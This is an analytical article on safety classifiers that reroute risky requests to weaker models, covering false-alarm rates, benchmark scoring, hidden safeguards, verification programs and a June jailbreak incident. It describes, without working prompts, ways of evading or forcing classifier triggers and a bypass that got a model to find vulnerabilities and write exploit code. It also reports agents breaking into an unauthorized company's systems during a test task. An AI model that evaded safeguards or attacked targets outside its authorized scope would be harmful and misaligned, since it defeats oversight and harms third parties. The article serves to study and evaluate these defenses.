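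The blocked requests in the bottom two categories mostly belong to the safety margin. Anthropic sets the boundary so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin allows for classifier errors and gives some protection against deliberate tricks. If a rewording makes any request look slightly safer to the classifier, the requests that newly get through are those that were just over the boundary. With a wide margin, those are mostly harmless, and an attacker would need a much stronger trick to get dangerous requests through.

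The margin grew after the launch. When Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1, after a suspension in June, it added a classifier to block one reported bypass. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### The August biology update

For biology, Anthropic instead spent several weeks revising the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The update mostly helps students, healthcare professionals, and people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand lab results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular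 design still fall back to the weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Because Anthropic retrained the classifier, at least part of the reduction probably came from better detection and not just from a higher threshold. But the company says only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, and the 85% reduction doesn't show how many harmful requests it now misses. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update were harmful. If the new classifier catches all 20 and fires 150 times in total, the share of correct firings rises from 2% to 13%. If it misses five of them and fires 145 times, the reduction is 85.5% instead of 85%, which is too small a difference to reveal the misses.

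### The current rules

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 run under the same published rules as Fable 5. The descriptions of which cybersecurity and biology requests fall back to a weaker model are the same as when the rules covered only the first two models. Since the June launch, Anthropic has added to the fallback list a small set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips and building infrastructure for distributed training.

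Anthropic has also stopped using a fallback for distillation, so requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning now get no answer from any model. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but the change is consistent with the condition for fallback. Someone training a competing model can also learn from a slightly weaker model's reasoning, so W is not much smaller than H.

The rules don't give an overall firing rate for the newer models, but Anthropic warns security professionals to expect "high fallback rates" even though Fable can help with routine tasks. Under its billing rules, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, in order to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It does this only for biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026,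 so the false positive rate for cybersecurity must be higher.

Anthropic counts a firing as a false positive when the request is outside the classifier's scope, and dual-use biology research is inside it. When a vaccine researcher asks about growing a virus and gets Opus instead, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, so the case isn't counted as a false positive. The false positive rate in biology can therefore be low even if many harmless biologists get blocked.

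### When the fallback model gets stronger

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, improves on Opus 4.8 in every area, so it is a more useful fallback but possibly a more dangerous one. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic now chooses the fallback separately for each domain.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development |
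|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 is still less capable than Fable 5 at long, real-world biology research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so Opus 5 can answer biology questions redirected from Fable 5, with safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 will scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to generate exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for vulnerabilities may go to Opus 4.8.

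Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so it needed a biology gate similar to Fable's and couldn't take over as the biology fallback. A newer model can thus be too capable to serve as the fallback, which leaves an older model in that role.

Keeping the same fallback model becomes a bigger drawback each time the strong model improves, so F in the formula rises. A security engineer whose request falls back from Fable 5.2 gets Opus 4.8, which also answered in June, although Fable has been updated twice. Replacing the fallback with a newer model would lower F but raise W. Anthropic can avoid this choice for a while by giving the newer model its own narrower gate, as it did with Opus 5, but the chain of fallbacks has to end with either a model that is safe enough to answer or a refusal.

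The arrangement also relies on Anthropic's tests of the weaker model, Opus 5. If those tests missed a dangerous skill, even a perfect classifier would send every dangerous biology request to a model that could help with it, and only Opus 5's own safeguards could prevent it from helping.

### OpenAI's rerouting and account restrictions

OpenAI began using a fallback for cybersecurity in February 2026, four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

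Unlike Anthropic's gate, OpenAI's mostly applied to accounts. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases because the program wouldn't suit everyone.

Its API still restricts accounts. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the models that OpenAI rates High or Critical. The customer then gets an error instead of a weaker model's answer. If the customer is a business that gives each of its own users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend just the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organization. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain can also have individual requests blocked. (Codex, OpenAI's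 coding tool, has separate safeguards.)

Judging an account by many requests gives the company more evidence than judging it by one, as with Apple's planned threshold of 30 matching photos. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of a developer's requests, the developer sends 1,000 a week, and ten flags in a week lead to a suspension. If the errors are independent, an innocent developer has about a one in nine million chance of being suspended in any given week. But 500 such developers sharing one identifier would produce about 500 false flags a week and lose access almost immediately. The separate identifiers prevent this, although they don't help a penetration tester, whose false flags aren't independent because they come from the job itself.

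A mistaken suspension also does more harm than a mistaken fallback. The fallback affects one conversation, and the user can switch back. OpenAI's suspensions can last seven days unless the customer appeals successfully.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical, in September 2026 and made the model itself respond to the account's history. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the monitoring systems also consider more context for these users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, the public version was limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security problems, and barred from creating exploits.

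On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The API restrictions apply to every API model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, so they presumably apply to GPT-6.2 Astra too, unless OpenAI has rated it well below its predecessor.

### What an identity check adds

Classifiers can read only what a user sends, but Anthropic says that the difference between legitimate and harmful high-risk work is who is doing it and under what authorization. A penetration tester with a signed contract and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in the same words. The criminal can also claim to have a contract, so a statement in the prompt is weak evidence. Verifying a user's identity and employer gives the company information that no classifier could get from the text.

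Verifying users changes the base rate of harm. Suppose one in 200 requests for a working exploit from unverified users comes from an attacker, but only one in 20,000 from verified security firms. The classifier gives identical requests from the two groups the same score. If the company switches to the weaker model whenever the probability of harm exceeds one in 1,000, it should do so for the unverified user and let the strong model answer the verified one. Verification divides the odds of harm by about 100, which has the same effect as raising the threshold on the classifier's odds 100-fold for that user. OpenAI's stricter treatment of high-risk accounts lowers the threshold instead.

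Verification can also make attackers more cautious, because a verified identity is harder to replace than an anonymous account and easier to trace.

Some programs go further and remove the classifiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers of its program for defenders. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. By the cost rule, turning a classifier off makes sense only if even verified users' most suspicious requests are unlikely enough to be harmful. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program instead keeps biology safeguards but loosens them for verified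 organizations, which get access to the company's most capable models.

Programs like these have become common. Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers in October 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, and Google gave vetted defenders the first access to Gemini 4 Argon. But verified users don't always get the newest model. An organization that already used Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's program can get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but Opus 5.5 isn't available in the program. Researchers without an employer may find it harder to qualify, although OpenAI has begun giving individuals early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

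A company also has to know the relevant facts about its users. In June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Even after a correct identity check, an employee of a verified firm can turn malicious, or somebody can steal the firm's credentials. OpenAI therefore limits each approval to a particular person or service, project and model. It also sets GPT-6 Cyber, its newest security model, to accept API requests by default only from networks approved in advance.

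An identity check also doesn't establish that a user has permission to attack a particular target. OpenAI tells developers whose AI agents can take sensitive actions to compare each action with the approved scope before it runs, and to stop the agent if that review isn't available.

The agent can also exceed its scope when the user is honest. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorized targets and tested it on difficult tasks surrounded by services that were easy to break into. Riley reports that the model attacked an unauthorized target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

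## What false alarms cost users and evaluators

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and it is a poor guide to how often they trigger for any particular user. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology or chemistry and 95% of those fall back to Opus, while only 2% of other sessions do. The overall rate is then 4.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure, yet people in the first group can hardly use Fable.

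A session counts once whether it contains one fallback or ten, and long sessions have more chances to contain one. The share of sessions with a fallback could fall even if the classifiers don't improve, because a biologist who expects a fallback may stop choosing Fable.

### What outside testers measured

Most fallbacks on a benchmark are false alarms, in the sense that an answer would have done no harm, because the questions come from test writers rather than attackers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Most of these tasks were science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and 2% on the company's own benchmark of real-world work tasks.

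The Decoder compared the 8% with Anthropic's 5%, and both figures can be right. The 8% is a share of tasks in the index, which contains far more science than ordinary use does, while Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens in its test of Fable 5.1. That doesn't show that the share of tasks flagged had halved, since a flagged task may need only a short answer.

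According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. This gap doesn't measure the effect of switching models, because the two groups contain different tasks. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently.

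The clearest breakdown of false alarms by subject comes from a very small test. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, one pseudonymous user gave Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safety classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
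|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the user picked, and the user expected blocks in virology. The samples are also too small to compare subjects precisely. If high-school biology and virology had the same true block rate, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would still occur about one time in ten. But 15 blocks out of 15 is good evidence that the rate for high-school biology was very high, probably above 80%. That agrees with Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked.

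The computer security result is harder to reconcile with other tests, because Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports many refusals on questions related to cybersecurity. A likely explanation is that the classifier reacts more to practical work, such as running commands on a computer, than to textbook knowledge.

### Scores that mix two models

In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Opus's correct answers to blocked questions account for the entire difference, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the test. On the Vals Index, which covers a broader range of work, the same change in scoring lowered Fable's score by only about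 0.2 percentage points.

A third scoring method is to leave out the tasks with a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the resulting score for two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, and SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, which means keeping online services running.

| Benchmark and model | Fallback answers count | Fallbacks count as failures | Only tasks without a fallback |
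|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | Unknown |
| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.1% | 74.9% | Unknown |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 by itself, and a fallback model helped solve 32 of the 195. The score for the same run is therefore 11% if every task with a fallback counts as a failure, 23% if successes with a fallback count, and 42% if tasks with a fallback are excluded.

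Counting fallback answers shows what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, but the score combines two models' performance. Counting fallbacks as failures shows what a developer gets without a fallback, but the score largely measures the classifiers. Leaving out the tasks that triggered a fallback comes closest to measuring Fable alone, but only on the topics its classifiers accept, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

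Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, used the third method and scored Fable 5 at 92.9 and Opus 4.8 at 92.0 on 917 tasks. It excluded 26 other tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished. Counting those as zeros would lower Fable's score to about 90.3 and probably erase its lead.

Testing the model without its classifiers would measure its full ability, but the results would describe Mythos 5, which the public can't buy. Evaluators still need that test for some purposes, such as finding out how much a model could help someone build a weapon, because they can't learn what the model knows from a blocked answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports some results for Mythos 5 and others for Fable 5, depending on what each test is for.

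An evaluator who isn't looking for refusals can easily mistake them for inability. *Fallbacks*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to its testing software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero and so looks just like a real failure. The software can stop a test when a refusal occurs, or record which model produced each answer. It can't always identify the reason for a refusal, because Anthropic's API doesn't report which category of classifier fired when a fallback model answers the request.

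Some evaluators couldn't run their tests. Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and find false alarms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests under that rule because it didn't want to hand over the questions.

Scores also go out of date when Anthropic changes a classifier. After the company restored access to Fable in July with a broader cybersecurity classifier, the model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier but doesn't report how many tasks triggered a fallback, so other changes may have contributed. A useful report of Fable's performance would give the date, the fallback rate in each field, and the scores with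 and without fallback answers.

### How users find out

Anthropic's apps show which model answered, and API refusals include a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. For customers who use Fable through Amazon's cloud service, AWS also describes a token that gives credit toward retrying a refused request on another model. Some other interfaces switch models automatically and record the switch only in a log. Evaluators using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus had answered, because the answers didn't mention the switch.

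A notice lets the user rephrase the question, choose another model, treat the answer with more caution or report a mistake. Anthropic asks people to flag false alarms through its apps or an appeal form, and says it uses these reports to tune the classifiers.

### The hidden safeguards

At launch, Fable didn't tell users when one of its safeguards was active. This safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, which now fall back to Opus. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original description from the 319-page system card. Fable would still answer these requests, but the system would make it less effective. It could do this by altering the prompt, retraining a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction.

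Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of sabotage within hours of the launch on June 9. Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. By June 11 it had revised the system card, and flagged requests were to fall back openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests do.

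Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it sooner and expected very few false alarms. The blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that evaders learn from every visible fallback that an attempt has failed, so the company has to flag many more harmless requests to make up for that advantage. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false alarms for a while.

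Critics mainly objected that users could no longer trust the answers. Lambert wrote that he couldn't rely on Fable for his work building models, though he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters. Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the safeguard visible doesn't address that objection, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

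Anthropic was probably right that hiding the safeguard would mean fewer false alarms, but each one would have been much worse. Suppose the system weakens 1% of the answers a researcher gets about training code, and 5% of the other answers are poor for ordinary reasons. About one in six poor answers has then been weakened deliberately, and the researcher can't tell which. They could spend days looking for a bug in their own work, or abandon a good idea because Fable's version of it failed.

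Hidden safeguards also affect people whose answers the system never weakens, because they can't rule out that it has. As thezvi argues, a visible safeguard affecting ten times as many requests can be less disruptive than a hidden one that makes a large share of users suspicious. Users also can't appeal a false alarm they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways to check whether false alarms were as rare as it expected. Evaluators would have had no log entries they could use to tell weakened answers from normal ones.

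A hidden trigger can leave the model at full strength on a benchmark and weaken it for a customer whose request looks suspicious. In the company's defense, thezvi points out that every AI developer already suppresses some outputs through training, and that users can't see this either. But those limits are part of the model that everyone tests.

The critics therefore had the better argument against hiding a change to the answer. But hiding a trigger is much easier to defend when a false alarm doesn't change what the user receives. For example, few users would need to know that a probe had sent their conversation to a second classifier that then cleared it.

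### The burden on biologists and security staff

Anthropic defends its broad visible triggers on the grounds that they allowed an earlier release. According to thezvi, the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of sessions was using Opus in all of them, because Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable without strong safeguards. Opus 4.8 also remained available on the same terms as before. If Anthropic had held Fable back until it had the narrower biology classifier in August, programmers and lawyers would have waited about two months longer, and biologists would still have been using Opus in the meantime.

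A biologist whose request falls back is sometimes worse off than one who chose Opus from the start, which weakens this otherwise good argument for the launch. In the test with 120 exam questions, Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer from Opus, and the user warned that one such error could stop a larger job. A classifier can also stop Fable partway through a task, after the customer has paid for some of the output.

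LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found many such interruptions in September, after the August retuning. It ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at its benchmark tasks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that users don't lose this progress.

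The refusals covered much ordinary research. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark and none of the long tasks. It never refused questions about zebrafish or mice, and it readily wrote code for cleaning up data, but it often refused to interpret human genetic variants that affect how patients respond to drugs. The refusal rate also varied with the surrounding software. On one benchmark, it was 49.3% when LatchBio ran the model in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. The tasks carried the same risk in both programs, so something other than risk must have caused many of these refusals.

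Security and operations staff bear a similar burden, and the early-release argument applies less here because Anthropic broadened the cybersecurity classifier after the launch. In Mercor's tests, Fable's score on diagnosing faults from system records fell from 69.7% to 50.3% after the July change, while its score on building software integrations fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%. It solved 243 of 480 professional-services tasks, compared with 246 before. Engineers who investigate website crashes might therefore have run into the new classifier every day, even though consultants would hardly have noticed it.

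The benefit of an early launch also ends once Anthropic would have been ready to release Fable without the broad triggers. After that, people affected by the triggers still get a weaker model. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models while expanding its support for scientists. Vetted researchers and security teams can now apply for fuller access, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes, so most of the burden falls on people who don't qualify or haven't applied.

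Each false alarm now does less harm to biologists' work because the fallback models are better. Opus 5 now answers their flagged requests. In September, Artificial Analysis scored it 63 on its general index, compared with 66 for Fable 5.1 and 62 for the original Fable 5. Opus 5 is still weaker at long biology research projects. Security staff have gained less because their flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8. They can choose Opus 5 from the start, and it falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

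## How triggers are gamed

Most of the error rates so far come from inputs by people who weren't trying to influence the trigger. People who are trying can stop a trigger from firing when it should (evasion), for example by disguising a request for malware as ordinary work. They can also make it fire when it shouldn't (forced firing), as when a television advertisement wakes a speaker.

If a gate is default-on, the component runs unless the trigger fires, so an attacker can make it run when it shouldn't by evading the trigger. If the gate is default-off, the attacker has to make the trigger fire instead. Forcing the trigger to fire can also be a nuisance in a default-on gate. For example, suspicious text on a web page could move an innocent user who asks about the page to a weaker model.

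### The advertisement that woke Google Home

In April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television ad in which an employee says he doesn't have time to list everything in a Whopper, then asks, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) described the plan on the day of the release. When the ad aired, Google Home speakers near a television read aloud from the Whopper's Wikipedia page. Burger King had replaced the text of that page with advertising copy, according to *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017).

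Burger King made a TV advertisement that deliberately activated Google Home speakers, without working with Google. ETCentric's *Google Blocks Burger King Ad From Activating Google Home* reports that the advertisement stopped activating the speakers within hours. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that the speakers still answered when a real person asked the same question. Google presumably blocked that recording, which would not stop another company from making its own.

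The wake-word detector correctly recognized "Okay Google", which somebody did say, so better speech recognition wouldn't have helped. A check on who was speaking would have helped, but it would also have shut out the owner's guests.

### Wearing down the operator

An attacker can also set off false alarms to change how people respond to real ones. If a burglar triggers a shop's alarm every night for a week, the owner may switch it off, and the burglar can break in on the eighth night.

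Suppose a burglar alarm normally goes off three times a year, twice for real break-ins. If someone triggers 20 more false alarms in a year, the share that are real falls from 67% to 9%. The owner then has good reason to ignore the alarm, even though the sensor is as accurate as before.

Operators of misuse classifiers face pressure from user complaints. Anthropic uses reports of false alarms to tune its classifiers, so a coordinated group could try to loosen them by reporting correct blocks as mistakes. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier by retraining it on revised rules, which is harder to exploit than a threshold that rises whenever enough users complain.

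### Why a cheap feature is cheap to fake

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) develops a theory of how people respond to a rule used to judge them. It begins with the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could choose students by how many books their parents own, but once parents found out, they could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

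The theory describes a game with three steps:

1. A designer publishes a rule that accepts some inputs and rejects others.
2. A person whose input is x may change it to y, at a cost of c(x, y).
3. The rule judges y, but the designer wants the verdict that is correct for x.

Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection is worth −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains them 2. A person whose input would be rejected therefore changes it only if they can reach some acceptable input at a loss of less than 2. With a misuse classifier, acceptance means the trigger does not fire.

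Suppose a review site holds back reviews by authors with too few earlier ones. It has 100 honest authors with 5 to 14 earlier reviews, ten at each number, and 100 spammers with 0 to 4, twenty at each number. If nobody changes their behavior in response to the rule, holding back reviews by authors with fewer than five earlier ones stops every spammer and no honest author.

Suppose a published spam review earns $3.50 and each filler review costs $1 to write. A spammer will write up to three fillers to get past the rule. The table shows what happens if honest authors don't write fillers.

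| Minimum number of earlier reviews | Spam reviews published | Honest reviews held back | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If both errors are equally bad, the best minimum rises from five reviews to eight, because a spammer is willing to fake three.

Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone responds to the rule, including honest people. A minimum of eight reviews then gives no errors, because the 30 honest authors below it write the extra reviews too. Those authors spend $60 worth of effort on reviews that nobody needs, which Hardt and colleagues don't count against the rule.

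The site could instead ask for proof of purchase. Suppose ten honest authors have lost their receipts and five spammers happen to own the product, so this rule makes 15 errors. On old data it does worse than counting reviews, which made none. But if the product costs $5, no spammer will buy it to earn $3.50, so the rule still makes 15 errors after spammers respond, compared with 30 for the best review count. If checking 200 receipts costs the site $30, switching is worthwhile when an error costs more than $2. The rule stops working if a spam review becomes worth more than $5.

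Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this for costs of the form

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}

where g(x) is what it costs to have the input x in the first place. The best rule is then a threshold on g, and it is higher than it would otherwise be by the amount people are willing to pay. If the cost is a weighted sum of changes to the features, a feature that costs nothing to change gets no weight in the rule, however well it predicted the right answer before people knew about it.

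The researchers tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words, capital letters and earlier posts. They set the cost of removing a link or a phone number ten times higher, because spam without one earns less. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real responses, and they call their cost figures "rather arbitrary".

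Attackers can easily reword a request to try to evade a misuse classifier, but they still need an answer with usable instructions. This is a reason to check the model's answer as well as the request, although attackers can try to disguise answers too.

The theory also requires the designer to know how much effort each change takes, but the effort needed to fool a language model's safeguards is hard to estimate and changes as techniques spread. Hardt and colleagues show that even when the designer knows the effort involved, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal. In practice, developers have to find weaknesses by having people attack the system.

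### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a well-known jailbreaker (someone who finds ways around AI safeguards) called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its protections. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had only overcome the model's own refusals, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers, and that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable.

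A report by Amazon researchers had much greater consequences. They had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon called US officials about the report on Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies contacted the government that evening or the next morning. Early Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat.

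The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

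Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Its main evidence was that weaker models could do the same things. When Anthropic later tested this, several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

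Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. An official said the government didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

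The tests on weaker models are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a technique that exposes a harmless skill might also expose a dangerous one. Anthropic says this technique exposed no skill unique to Mythos and only reached into the safety margin. Anthropic's account has some support from researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the same Commerce Department that sent the order. They tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

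The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had worked with the government to train. The classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in some of the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

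Anthropic hasn't published how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, but even a small increase could affect many people. If 1,000 requests a day used the technique and 10 million were ordinary coding requests, the classifier would block about 990 attempts a day, but wrongly flagging an extra 0.1% of the ordinary requests would add 10,000 false alarms.

The benefit is also smaller than it looks from the 99% figure, which applies to one known technique. Attackers can look for another. The system also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, the new classifier helps mainly by making it harder to develop the technique into one that reaches Fable's more dangerous skills.

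### A scale for the severity of a bypass

Part of the dispute was that companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What raises the score |
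|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it, and might raise it if, for example, no fix is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other axes.

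Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a bypass that let a model discover the vulnerability would have been severe if no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would score zero.

On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would presumably score CJS-0 or close to it. A government that doubted the comparison with weaker models would score it higher. The two sides would still disagree, but their disagreement would now be about the scale's capability axis, and they could see which test would help settle it.

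Adding the scores can give a devastating technique too low a level if only one trusted researcher knows it, because it gets no points for discoverability. Its discoverability score would rise to the maximum as soon as someone published it, and a company that had delayed a fix because of the lower level could suddenly have no time left to make one. Reviewers could prevent this by using the rule that lets them raise a level, if they think to apply it.

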